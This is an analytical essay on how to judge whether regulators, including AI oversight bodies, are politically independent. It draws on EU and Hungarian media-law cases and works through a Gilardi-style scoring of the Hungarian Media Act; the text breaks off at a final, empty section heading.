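# Testing whether AI oversight bodies are politically independent: what statutes show and what they miss

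## What it means for a regulator to be independent or captured

An independent regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for an industry without taking orders from ministers or members of parliament. Governments have set up such regulators for telecoms, energy, finance and broadcasting, and several governments now run public bodies that test or supervise artificial intelligence. The law that creates a regulator often contains clauses meant to prevent political interference, such as fixed terms of office and limits on dismissal. An outsider can read these clauses but will find it much harder to establish whether the regulator behaves independently.

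Klubrádió, a Budapest radio station critical of the Hungarian government, lost its frequency in 2021 through a decision that followed Hungarian media law closely, so checking the decision against that law alone would have revealed no problem. The Media Council, which awards broadcasting licences, refused to renew the station's contract because the station had twice broken a duty to report monthly on its broadcasting quotas, and the law rules out renewal after a repeated breach, however small. Hungary's supreme court upheld the refusal because, according to Sorbán (2026) in *Rejection of Klubrádió’s frequency license renewal application ruled unlawful*, the Media Council had no discretion once the statutory ground was present. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026) that both the refusal and the law behind it were disproportionate.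 In *The Frequencies of Freedom* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Melinda Rucz accepts that the Media Council formally only applied its statute, and places the refusal in a decade of pressure on independent media.

### Definitions

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) define an agency's political independence as the degree to which it makes day-to-day decisions without inducements or threats from politicians and without considering what politicians would prefer. Formal independence is the protection from politics written into the laws that create and govern the agency, while actual independence is how independently it makes decisions in practice.

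The clause about preferences widens the definition considerably. A regulator whose chair never hears from the minister, but guesses what the minister would like and decides accordingly, lacks actual independence, even though no letter or phone record will show it. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, similarly split independence into two conditions, that the regulator forms its own preferences and that it can act on them. A board of party loyalists may have complete freedom to act and still fail the first condition, because its preferences came from the party.

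A regulator's independence is distinct from its power. Several older measures rated regulators as more independent the more powers they had, so a central bank with many policy instruments scored higher than one with few. Hanretty and Koop object in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that a body may use limited powers freely, or have wide powers and no independence in using them. Combining independence and power in one measure also makes research harder to interpret, because a good result might come from the regulator's freedom or from its having adequate tools. The distinction matters for AI because an institute that can only test models and publish its findings could be more independent than an authority that can levy fines.

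Independence does not guarantee good regulation either. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent both on paper and in practice, yet it was publicly blamed for a "light-touch" approach that failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

Capture is the opposite of independence, and most writing about it concerns industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone alleging capture should offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, demonstrate that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A rule's benefit to firms is weak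 evidence of capture, since almost every rule benefits somebody. Capture also comes in degrees, and a weakly captured regulator may still do more good than no regulator.

Political capture is control of a regulator by a government or party, which uses the regulator's powers for political ends. The definition of industry capture is hard to apply to politics because an elected government has some claim to direct its regulator, while a firm has none. Carpenter and Moss note that some people treat the repeated decisions of elected representatives as the best measure of the public interest, and by that measure a government could hardly capture a regulator. The definition therefore depends on what counts as a political end. A minister who openly tells a regulator to put child safety ahead of competition is making policy, but one who wants a hostile station taken off the air is pursuing a political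 end. The difference shows in whether the instruction would stay the same if the station changed its politics. Many real cases are harder to classify. For example, a government that tells a testing institute to drop a line of research may be setting priorities or retaliating.

### Why governments give power away, and why they want some back

The usual explanation for why governments create independent regulators is that doing so makes their promises believable. A government that opens a state telephone monopoly to competition needs private firms to invest, but those firms fear that it will favour the old monopoly once they have done so. A minister can promise them fair treatment and change course next year, so the government hands the decisions to a body outside the minister's control. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, adds that a government that expects to lose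 office may delegate so that its successors cannot easily undo its policies.

Governments also delegate to independent regulators because a specialised body can build up knowledge that a ministry lacks. Hanretty and Koop point out another reason, that politicians can shift the blame for unpopular decisions onto a regulator they do not control. This works only while the public believes the regulator is independent, so a government has reason to keep up the appearance of independence even after it has stopped respecting it in practice.

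These motives are stronger in some fields than in others. Gilardi and Maggetti report that utility regulators have markedly more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment, where governments have less need to reassure investors. An AI oversight body concerned mainly with safety resembles the second group, so a founding law with few independence clauses would be fairly ordinary and weak evidence that anyone intends to control the body.

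The case for political control rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president or a minister but not a commissioner. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, served seven-year terms, and the statute let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, citing his administration's priorities rather than any of these causes. The Court ruled for him by six votes to three and struck down the protection, reasoning that officers who wield the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. It added that freedom from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress.

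The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officers. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their removal protection in a ruling the same day, should be the exception. I think the accountability argument needs a distinction that is missing from both sides' main positions.

Accountability is a good reason for an elected president to set general policy, but a weaker reason for letting politics decide individual cases, where a firm or a broadcaster can fairly expect the same treatment whomever it supports. The ruling covers both policy and individual cases, because the Court counts the FTC's in-house adjudication as executive power.

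The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar clauses at dozens of other American agencies as legally precarious. The clauses remain in law unless Congress repeals them, so someone who reads only the statutes will think those agencies have a protection that courts may no longer enforce.

### Steering a regulator without breaking its statute

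The simplest way for a government to influence a regulator is to appoint its own people, who will need little instruction afterwards. The timing of appointments matters as much as who is appointed. If a chair's term ends just after each election, every new government gets its own chair without dismissing anyone. A chair who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please whoever grants it. Letting parliament choose may not help. Hanretty and Koop observe that the cabinet often commands a parliamentary majority, and that voting systems that give each faction its own seats can produce extremely partisan boards.

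A government can also change the law. Even if a clause protects the chair, a new statute can end the chair's term by merging or abolishing the regulator. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, note that regulators rarely have constitutional protection, so a simple majority, or sometimes a government decree, can cut their powers or close them. Governments may also set up a second body in the same field, leaving the old one with less to do.

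Rangoni and Thatcher studied telecoms and electricity regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2000 to 2020. Politicians made many attempts to curb these regulators, but they abandoned or reversed most of them or let them lapse, and they gave the regulators new powers over the same period. The strongest explanation was legal pressure from the European Union, though it did not fit Britain, where curbs were rare. The protection therefore came largely from outside national statutes, and an AI oversight body in a country without a similar outside enforcer would lack it. A failed attempt may still make a regulator more cautious, and a count of enacted laws would miss that effect.

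A government can also influence a regulator less visibly, through its budget and staffing. A ministry that funds a regulator each year can cut its budget without finding it at fault, and one that controls hiring and salaries can weaken it without changing its legal mandate. Fees from regulated firms reduce this dependence on the government but may increase the industry's influence. Institutes that test advanced AI models are highly exposed to budget and staffing pressure because they need scarce engineers and expensive computing power.

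The last lever is the choice of which breaches to pursue, since most regulators see more than they can handle. Selective enforcement means treating the same breach differently depending on the politics of whoever committed it. Rucz, drawing on work by the media scholar Marius Dragomir, describes it as a standard technique of media capture, in which the regulator uses its ordinary tools to strengthen loyal outlets and weaken critical ones. Each decision can be lawful on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares the penalties that critical and friendly stations received for the same offence.

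### AI oversight bodies and the broadcasting comparison

An AI oversight body is any public body that tests, supervises or enforces rules on AI systems, whether or not it has legal powers. AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate advanced models. They work mostly by agreement with the companies that build the models, and usually cannot compel those companies to cooperate or punish them. Enforcement authorities apply a statute and can demand documents or impose penalties, as the national authorities under the European Union's AI Act can. Coordinating offices write strategy and align the work of ministries. Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, is one. Their job is to carry out government policy, so following the government does not make them captured.

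Hanretty and Koop reserve the term "independent agency" for bodies that are not hierarchically subordinate to elected politicians, which excludes an institute inside a ministry. Such an institute may still have a fair amount of actual independence. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries routinely give ministers broad powers that nobody expects them to use except in an emergency. Elsewhere, politicians habitually ignore the restraints the law puts on them. The same statutory text can therefore understate independence in one country and overstate it in another.

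Broadcast regulators are a useful comparison for AI oversight bodies. Both oversee a few prominent organisations whose conduct is of direct interest to the government, and both apply vague standards that leave room for judgement. Broadcasting also has a long record of capture, with named stations and dated decisions, on which to try out a test of independence.

A broadcast regulator grants or refuses licences, and a refused applicant can go to court, as Klubrádió did. Most AI testing institutes issue no licences, which limits the comparison. Political control of an institute would more likely show up as a model it never tested or a finding it never published, and there would be no refused applicant to complain. Capture by politicians and capture by industry may also be harder to tell apart. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency cannot serve both, so one with little independence from politicians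 should have more from industry. That assumes politicians and industry want different things, but a government set on helping its national AI companies may want exactly what the companies want.

### False assurance and false alarm

A test of independence can pass a captured body or fail an independent one. Making the test stricter usually makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

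Carpenter and Moss concede that insisting on proof of intent may lead them to miss some industry capture. They accept that risk because they think observers see capture far too readily and then call for the regulator's abolition. Their preference does not automatically suit an AI oversight body. If other governments or the public rely on an institute's word that a model is safe, false assurance could do more harm than a mistaken charge of capture.

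The meaning of a test result also depends on the share of bodies that are captured. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 bodies in 100 are captured, and that a test catches 8 of them but also fails 18 of the 90 independent ones. Only 8 of the 26 bodies that fail are captured, so failing is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove capture. Of the 74 that pass, 2 are captured and can now cite the result as evidence of their independence.

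Testing a regulator's independence by reading its statute can err both ways. The Media Council would pass a check on whether it followed its law, while an institute inside a ministry would fail a check for independence clauses even if no minister had ever interfered with it. A trial could measure how often such errors occur. A reader would see only the laws governing a set of regulators whose conduct is well known, some captured and some independent, with their names hidden. The results would show how many regulators the reader sorted correctly and how many captured ones the reader mistook for independent.

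## What the law requires of media and AI regulators

Two EU laws set standards for the independence of media regulators, against which a regulator's statute can be judged. They are Article 30 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, and Article 7 of the European Media Freedom Act of 2024. The directive obliges each member state to pass national rules that achieve a set result, while the Act is a regulation and applies directly.

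The Media and Journalism Research Center (2025) assessed Hungary against Article 30. Hungarian law described the media and telecoms authority, NMHH, as independent, but Fidesz, then the ruling party, fully controlled the appointment of its president and the Media Council's members. The Center criticised the lack of transparency in nominations and said the appointments reflected the government's interests rather than the impartiality that both EU laws require.

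On that reading, a state can copy every independence clause into its statute and still breach Article 30 through the people it appoints. This is a research centre's view, not a court's. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) surveys the latest European media cases, and none of the rulings it covers was decided on Article 30. But the European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Hungary under both laws in December 2025, partly over the independence of public broadcasting.

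### Interference by ministers and parliaments

The clearest judicial statements in Cole's survey come from an Italian dispute over television frequencies. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, had set up a bidding process for the frequencies. A minister suspended it by decree, and parliament later annulled it by law. Europa Way, a company seeking frequencies, challenged this and lost in a Lazio court in 2014. On appeal, the Italian judges asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the Framework Directive, an EU telecoms law. The Court answered in 2017 that the directive bars a national legislature from annulling an allocation procedure that the competent regulator is still running.

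Italy's highest administrative court upheld part of the company's claim but refused to compensate it for the cost of its original bid. Europa Way then took its case to the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In November 2025 the Strasbourg court found that Italy had violated the company's freedom of expression. It stressed regulators' role in protecting media pluralism and held that the interference had undermined AGCOM's independence. It also found that Italian law gave too little protection against arbitrary decisions.

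Both courts objected to the removal of an ongoing procedure from the regulator's hands. In Cole's account, neither relied on proof that ministers wanted a particular bidder to win. An outsider can therefore apply the Italian rule fairly easily, because a decree or statute that halts a procedure has a date and a published text. The rule would not cover a case in which the regulator's chair dropped the procedure after a private call from the minister. The company also had to wait more than eleven years after its first defeat for the Strasbourg judgment.

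Parliament can steer a regulator without stopping its work. A 2021 Hungarian law restricted minors' access to content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment. It also required the Media Council to ask other EU states to act against broadcasters under their jurisdiction. The Court of Justice ruled against the law in April 2026, and Cole lists the Media Council's new duty as a breach of Articles 2 and 3(1) of the audiovisual directive, not of Article 30. An assessor who looks only for instructions from ministers would miss this one because parliament wrote it into the statute.

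A law can also be unlawful because of the risk its powers create. A 2023 Hungarian law set up the Sovereignty Protection Office, which investigates people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests. In February 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott concluded in a non-binding opinion for the Court of Justice that the law breached EU law on several grounds. One ground, which Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary*, was that the prospect of an investigation and an accusatory public report could lead journalists to censor themselves. This ground does not depend on whether the Office has used its powers against a given journalist.

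The courts also could not review the Office's investigative powers. Freedom from outside control can therefore count against a public body. An assessor should distinguish freedom from ministers, which independence requires, from freedom from the courts.

### Limits on the regulator's own decisions

An independent regulator must still act within its statute. The Greek broadcasting regulator, ESR, fined two online news portals for videos that violated human dignity, although Greek law did not require internet broadcasters to respect it. The Court of Justice held in June 2025 that this gap in Greek law breached the audiovisual directive. It still ruled out the fines, because a regulator may not punish conduct that the law does not explicitly cover.

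In an Estonian case, the telecoms operator Elisa Eesti needed permission to use Huawei equipment in its networks. The authorities judged the equipment a security risk because they regarded Huawei as a high-risk supplier. In March 2026 an advocate general advised the Court that general suspicion of a company is not enough, and that the authorities would have to assess the specific equipment and how the operator uses it. Such a duty also helps outside assessors, because a regulator that must tie its reasons to evidence will find it harder to present a government's preference as a technical finding.

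A court can rule against a regulator's decision without considering who controls the regulator. In the Klubrádió case, according to Cole, the Court of Justice of the European Union found breaches of telecoms rules, good administration and freedom of expression. Cole's list of breaches includes no finding on the Media Council's independence.

### What carries over to AI oversight bodies

Article 30, Article 7 and the telecoms rule in the Italian case protect media and telecoms regulators. An AI oversight body cannot rely on these rules, even where a government has assigned AI oversight to a regulator they already cover, because its AI work may fall outside their scope. Its protection has to come from its own founding law or from general law.

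The media cases suggest what to look for in an AI body. One question is whether a minister or parliament can halt an evaluation that has already begun, which for a testing institute would be the closest equivalent of the annulled Italian auction. The Hungarian assessment suggests another question, whether outsiders can see how the government chose the body's head. The Estonian opinion is relevant to any body that tests models from a foreign developer, where a government may already have decided that the developer is untrustworthy. These comparisons can inform judgement, but they create no legal duties for an AI body.

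### Hungary's action against the Media Freedom Act

On 10 July 2024, Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the whole Media Freedom Act or, failing that, specific provisions, including Article 7. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024) summarises ten grounds for the challenge.

Hungary's broadest argument concerns the EU's power to pass the act. The EU relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Hungary argued that the act's true aim was to promote democracy and the rule of law through media freedom, and that Article 114 does not cover this aim. It added that the act does not identify the market obstacles it is meant to remove, and that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify EU legislation.

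Hungary also objected to the use of a regulation instead of a directive, because a regulation lets states add only stricter rules of their own. It argued that Article 7 in particular is disproportionate and too uncertain.

The argument about Article 114 is the greater threat to Article 7, because it could lead the Court to annul the whole act even if it found nothing wrong with the rules on regulators. Article 30 would remain in force either way, because Hungary's action does not challenge it.

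The case was still pending on 27 January 2026, when the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) and academic researchers prepared observations on it. Cole listed the case in May without reporting an opinion or judgment.

Hungary changed government that spring, after Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two thirds of the seats in the election of 12 April. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. In June parliament amended the media law, partly to implement the act that the previous government had sued to annul. The amendments set new rules for appointing and dismissing the regulator's leaders, including, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, open competitions for the Media Council's seats and the presidency of NMHH.

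The same legislation ended the terms of the Media Council's sitting president and members. A new majority used a statute to remove the old majority's appointees, which could free the regulator from political control or bring it under the new majority's control. Wahl cites the legal adviser Gábor Spuller, who argues that the Commission should ask whether Hungary is rebuilding independent institutions on transparent and accountable foundations, and not only whether violations have stopped. Spuller is writing about Hungary's reforms in general, but the test also applies to the Media Council.

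It is unclear whether Magyar's government is still pursuing the action against the Media Freedom Act. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026), reported on 17 November that the EU's judges had closed two other cases at Hungary's request, both about military aid to Ukraine. Those withdrawals make it more plausible that Hungary has dropped this case too, but don't establish it. If Hungary did withdraw, Article 7 would stay in force, and the Court would not rule in this case on whether the EU had the power to enact it.

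## How to score the independence written into a statute

Whether a government meets or breaches Article 30 doesn't show how its media law compares with a neighbour's. For that comparison, political scientists use a formal independence index, a number, usually from 0 to 1, that summarises the independence clauses of a statute. The assessor gathers the laws that govern a body, answers a fixed list of questions about them, scores each answer and combines the scores. Combining the scores is arithmetic, but the other steps require judgement, and two careful readers of the Hungarian Media Act could reach results almost 0.2 apart.

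### Gathering the texts

An assessor can start with the founding act but also needs to read the other laws that usually fill in parts of it. Hungary's Media Act of 2010, for example, leaves the status of the regulator's staff to the general law on public officials, ties the president's pay to the law on the National Bank, and leaves the budget to a separate act of parliament.

The assessor also has to choose which dated version of the statute to score. The English text of the act that NMHH publishes has hundreds of footnotes recording amendments, and some of the clauses that matter most for independence date only from 2013.

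Gilardi sent questionnaires to the regulators' own officials because the documents were hard to find and in too many languages. But officials know how people apply ambiguous clauses, so their answers may reflect practice, while the index should record only the law. *The independence of national regulatory authorities* (Lacourt 2025) now gives assessors of European media regulators a better starting point. It maps the rules on appointment, dismissal, budgets and reporting in the 27 EU states, Norway and four candidate countries. National experts answered a standard questionnaire, and the regulators checked the results.

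### Gilardi's index

Gilardi's index has 21 questions in five blocks. Six are about the agency head, and the same six are repeated for board members.

| Block | Question | Answers and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head; board members (six questions each) | Term of office | more than eight years 1.00; six to eight, 0.80; five, 0.60; four, 0.40; less than four, or at the appointer's discretion, 0.20; no fixed term 0.00 |
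| | Who appoints? | for the head, the board, and for the board, the head 1.00; a complex mix of parliament and government 0.75; parliament 0.50; government collectively 0.25; one or two ministers 0.00 |
| | Dismissal | impossible 1.00; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67; no provision 0.33; at the appointer's discretion 0.00 |
| | Other government office | no 1.00; with the government's permission 0.50; yes, or no provision 0.00 |
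| | Renewable term | no 1.00; once 0.50; more than once 0.00 |
| | Is independence a condition of appointment? | yes 1.00; no 0.00 |
| Government and parliament | Does the law state that the agency is independent? | yes 1.00; no 0.00 |
| | Obligations to the government | none 1.00; annual report for information 0.67; annual report that needs approval 0.33; full accountability 0.00 |
| | Obligations to parliament | same answers and scores |
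| | Who, other than a court, can overturn decisions? | nobody 1.00; a specialist body 0.67; the government, but only under certain conditions, 0.33; the government at will 0.00 |
| Money and organisation | Source of the budget | fees from the industry 1.00; fees and government 0.50; government 0.00 |
| | Control of the budget | agency 1.00; audit office or court 0.67; agency and government 0.33; government 0.00 |
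| | Internal organisation | agency 1.00; agency and government 0.50; government 0.00 |
| | Staffing | same answers and scores |
| Competence | Who regulates the field? | agency alone 1.00; with another independent authority 0.75; with parliament 0.50; with the government 0.25; agency only advises 0.00 |

The score for a block is the average of its answers, and the index is the average of the five block scores. Each block therefore counts for 0.20 of the index, however many questions it contains.

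Gilardi scored 106 cases in 17 West European countries and seven fields, from telecoms to food safety. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. Gilardi gave a 0 to the 23 cases where a ministry regulated the field directly. Without them the average rises to about 0.52, which is the fairer comparison for a separate agency. Sweden's medicines regulator scored 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44.

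An AI safety institute inside a ministry would score 0 under the rule Gilardi applied to ministries. An institute with its own statute but only an advisory role would get no points in the competence block, so it could score at most 0.80.

### Objections to the scoring

The competence block is the clearest case of the confusion between power and independence that Hanretty and Koop object to. It has only one question, so that question makes up a fifth of the total score, six times as much as the question on the head's term of office.

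Nobody has shown that competence deserves this weight. Gilardi weighted the blocks equally because nobody knew how much each contributes, but the weight of each question still depends on how the assessor groups them. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti used the weights they found most plausible in their older index of central bank independence, which at least makes the choice visible.

Statutes are also hard to score where they are silent. If an act does not say whether a board member may also hold government office, Gilardi's index scores it 0.00, the same as an act that expressly allows it. Yet drafters may have left the rule out because nobody in that country would think of combining the two jobs. Hanretty and Koop point out that indices also treat silence inconsistently. On dismissal, the central bank index scores silence as a prohibition, while Gilardi's scores it as close to permission.

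The gaps between scores are also guesses. A term that can be renewed without limit scores 0.00, one renewable once scores 0.50 and a non-renewable one scores 1.00, which treats the two gaps as equally important. Renewal threatens independence because a government can withhold it. That threat probably weakens after two terms, when many agency heads want to retire or move on, so the gap between one renewal and several may matter much less than the gap between none and one.

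For some questions even the order is doubtful. Gilardi scores appointment by parliament above appointment by the government, although the cabinet often controls parliament.

### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop instead estimate the weights from many statutes at once, using a method that examiners use. Examiners need not decide in advance which questions are hard or useful, because they can infer this from the pattern of answers across all the candidates. Here, the model treats agencies as the candidates, questions about the law as the exam questions, and formal independence as ability. Independence is a latent trait, which the model infers from the answers because nobody observes it directly.

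The method is called a graded response model, and its core is one equation:

yᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the formal independence of agency i, and yᵢⱼ is its hidden response to question j. The question's difficulty, αⱼ, shifts the response up or down equally for every agency. Its discrimination, βⱼ, is how strongly the response rises with independence, and εᵢⱼ is normally distributed random error. Thresholds then divide the hidden response into the answers that appear in the data. For example, if the response falls between the second and third thresholds, the agency's law gives the third answer on the scale. The model estimates the thresholds too, so the steps between answers can be uneven.

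This invented example shows the effect of discrimination. A yes-or-no question has a difficulty of 0, a threshold of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 1. An agency with independence 0 has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes". If the question's discrimination is 2, an agency with independence 1 has a 98 per cent chance, so the answer separates the two agencies well. If the discrimination is 0.2, the chance is only 58 per cent, so the answer barely separates them. A negative discrimination would mean that less independent agencies are more likely to give the answers meant to indicate independence.

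Hanretty and Koop found 502 organisations in the membership lists of international bodies, in the same seven fields Gilardi had covered, and 175 agencies answered their online survey. They asked what rules were written in the law and never used the word "independence", so that officials would be less tempted to make their own agency look good. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for poorer countries.

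To check the answers, Hanretty and Koop read the statutes of the 20 European competition authorities in the survey and coded them separately. Over 616 answers, the two sets of codes had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of the disagreement arose because Hanretty and Koop often could not tell from a statute whether a nomination was binding and recorded "no specific provisions", while the officials could usually give a definite answer.

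Four questions had discrimination close to zero or negative: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency owes parliament, and whether it alone regulates its field. Hanretty and Koop dropped them and ran the model again. Agencies with heavier reporting duties to parliament had more formal independence on the other questions, although Gilardi's scale scores them lower for those duties. In the foreword to Lacourt's study, Maja Cappello similarly warns against confusing independence with a lack of accountability.

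Among the remaining questions, those about the head and the board weighed more than in Gilardi's index, and those about running the organisation, such as its money and staff, weighed less. If there is time for only one question, the best is how long board members serve. Reluctant politicians found it hardest to concede full control over internal organisation and terms of more than six years for the head, and easy to hand control of the budget to an audit office. Agencies whose statutes didn't mention terms of office tended to have low independence, but the same wasn't true of dismissal, since agencies with no dismissal rule could have more formal independence than agencies with an explicit but weak one.

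The new weights also changed a finding. Gilardi had concluded that formal independence rises with the risk that rivals will replace the government, but falls again where that risk is very high. When Hanretty and Koop ran Gilardi's data through their model, the fall at very high risk disappeared.

The model gives a clause weight when it tends to appear alongside other independence clauses, which does not show that the clause protects the regulator. If governments of every sort keep control of appointments, the appointment rule will not vary with the rest of the statute and will get little weight, even if it determines how the regulator behaves. Hanretty and Koop allow that the method of appointment may still affect actual independence. Lacourt (2026), in *Mapping report on the independence of media national regulatory authorities (NRAs)*, lists appointments among the rules on which a media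 regulator's independence greatly depends. An assessor could reasonably leave the appointment rule out of the total and report it separately.

Estimating such a model requires data on many agencies. Someone judging one body can instead score it on Gilardi's index, then drop the four failed questions and see whether the score changes.

### The Hungarian Media Act in 2021

In the score below, the president of NMHH counts as the agency head and the Media Council's four ordinary members count as the board. The section numbers come from NMHH's English text of the act as it stood between March and September 2020. The appointment rule was the same in December 2021, when the head of state appointed András Koltay president of NMHH for nine years on the prime minister's proposal (NMHH, 2021).

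| Question | What the act provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Head:** term | nine years (s. 111/A) | 1.00 |
| Appointer | head of state, on the prime minister's recommendation (s. 111/A) | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest, a criminal conviction or six months' neglect of duty (s. 113) | 0.67 |
| Other government office | no (s. 118) | 1.00 |
| Renewable | no (s. 111/A) | 1.00 |
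| Independence a condition | no express clause | 0.00 |
| **Board:** term | nine years (s. 124) | 1.00 |
| Appointer | parliament (s. 124) | 0.50 |
| Dismissal | only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a false declaration of wealth (s. 129) | 0.67 |
| Other government office | no (s. 127) | 1.00 |
| Renewable | no (s. 125) | 1.00 |
| Independence a condition | no express clause | 0.00 |
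| **Government and parliament:** stated independence | yes (ss. 109, 123) | 1.00 |
| Obligations to the government | none in media regulation | 1.00 |
| Obligations to parliament | annual report, with no approval clause (ss. 119, 133) | 0.67 |
| Who can overturn decisions | only a court (s. 163) | 1.00 |
| **Money and organisation:** source | fees and state budget (s. 134) | 0.50 |
| Control of the budget | president proposes, parliament approves (s. 134) | 0.33 |
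| Internal organisation | the president approves the rules (s. 111) | 1.00 |
| Staffing | the authority sets its own policy (s. 110/A) | 1.00 |
| **Competence** | Media Council supervises broadcasting and runs the licence tenders (s. 132) | 1.00 |

The blocks come out as follows:

- Head: 3.67 ÷ 6 = 0.612
- Board: 4.17 ÷ 6 = 0.695
- Government and parliament: 3.67 ÷ 4 = 0.918
- Money and organisation: 2.83 ÷ 4 = 0.708
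- Competence: 1.000

They add up to 3.933, and dividing by five gives 0.79.

Only a few of Gilardi's 106 cases can have scored higher than Hungary's media regulator, since the highest reached 0.83. But Gilardi's sample contains no media regulators. Adriana Mutu scored 43 of them in *The regulatory independence of audiovisual media regulators* (2018). *The Institutional Design of Audiovisual Media Regulators* (Mutu 2018) reports that media regulators in emerging democracies had more formal independence than those in established ones. Hungary's high score is therefore less surprising than it looks next to Gilardi's West European average.

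Five of the answers are open to argument:

- **Who appoints the head.** The prime minister's choice is decisive at the start, which is why the table gives 0.00. But the president loses office unless parliament also elects him or her to chair the Media Council within about thirty days, and a coder could call that a mix of parliament and government. The answer would then be 0.75, and the total would rise by 0.025.
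- **Independence as a condition.** The act keeps party officials and employees out of these posts and forbids party politics, but never requires an appointee to be independent. The European Audiovisual Observatory, summarising the act when it was new, wrote that members should have no ties, formal or informal, to any party or to the government. A coder who accepted that reading would add 0.067.
- **Obligations to the government.** The authority "contributes to implementing the Government's policy" on frequencies and communications, according to section 109. If that amounts to a duty on the level of an annual report, the total falls by 0.017.
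- **Control of the budget.** Gilardi's answers do not include parliament. The table treats it as the government's equivalent and gives the authority credit for proposing the figures. Ignoring the proposal would cost 0.017.
- **Competence.** The Hungarian competition authority keeps its own power to investigate media markets. Counting it as a second regulator would cost 0.05.

The act scores 0.70 with every doubt settled against it and 0.88 with every doubt settled in its favour. The adjustments are oddly sized, since the deduction for the competition authority's overlapping role is twice the difference in score between a head whom the prime minister picks and one who also needs parliament's approval.

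Dropping the four questions that Hanretty and Koop rejected barely changes the score. The head and board blocks each become 0.734, relations with government and parliament becomes 1.000, and money and organisation stays at 0.708, so the average is still 0.79. This check is cruder than their model, which would also reweight the remaining questions, but the high score evidently does not depend on the four dropped.

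A 2013 amendment shows how easily a government can improve its score. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the original act gave both the president and the Media Council renewable nine-year terms. Parliament made the terms non-renewable. If they had been renewable without limit, that change alone added 0.067 to the score. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, in the *Memorandum on freedom of expression and media freedom in Hungary* (2021), considered the 2013 adjustments minor and wrote that they left the main causes for concern intact.

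### What the score leaves out

The table gives the Media Council 0.50 because parliament elects its members, and it would give the same score if parliament had six evenly matched parties. The act does contain protections for the opposition. According to NMHH's *The Media Council*, members must be elected by two thirds of the members of parliament present, and a committee with one member from each parliamentary group must first try to agree unanimously on the candidates. But if the committee fails to agree in time, two thirds of its votes are enough, weighted by the size of each group. A party with two thirds of the seats can therefore let the deadline pass and nominate every member by itself. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights notes that all four new members in December 2019 were the ruling party's nominees.

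Once such a majority exists, the clauses with the best scores can make a body less independent. A nine-year, non-renewable term with narrow grounds for dismissal protects whoever holds the post, including a loyalist whom the next government would like to remove. A nine-year term gets the top score on Gilardi's scale, but the Commissioner's complaint was that a political appointee would hold wide powers for that long.

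The score also leaves out convention. Section 111/A has the head of state appoint the president of NMHH on the prime minister's recommendation, but that wording alone does not settle whether the head of state may refuse. According to the Commissioner, the head of state may refuse only on formal grounds. Another country could have the same wording in its law and a head of state who regularly rejects the recommended candidates, yet the two laws would get the same score.

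Gilardi's index omits several relevant legal rules that Lacourt's mapping covers: whether a regulator's head gets notice before dismissal, whether the public can see the dismissal decision, whether a court can review it, and how the law prevents long vacancies. The index also scores who can overturn a regulator's decisions but excludes courts, so weak judicial review doesn't lower the score. The Commissioner found that the Media Council's fines took effect even while a broadcaster was challenging them, and that courts could not consider whether a penalty was proportionate. INDIREG, a study for the European Commission, has a much longer list of indicators and covers more topics.

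The largest omission from the score is how easily parliament can replace the statute. NMHH succeeded an older telecoms regulator in 2010, and the Media Council succeeded an older broadcasting board. A nine-year term still scored 1.00 on 26 June 2026, the day before the act that ended the Media Council members' mandates took effect (Sorbán, 2026, *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*).

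Gilardi handles this outside the index by counting a country's veto players, the parties and chambers that must agree to change a law. Regulators had less formal independence in countries with many veto players. Gilardi argues that a law that is hard to change already reassures investors, so governments there have less need to write independence clauses. A regulator in such a country may therefore have a modest score even though its statute is durable. Hungary's regulator had a high score, but one party with a large enough majority could rewrite its statute. An assessor should therefore record, next to the score, what majority can amend the act and whether a single party holds it.

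## How well a statute's score predicts independence in practice

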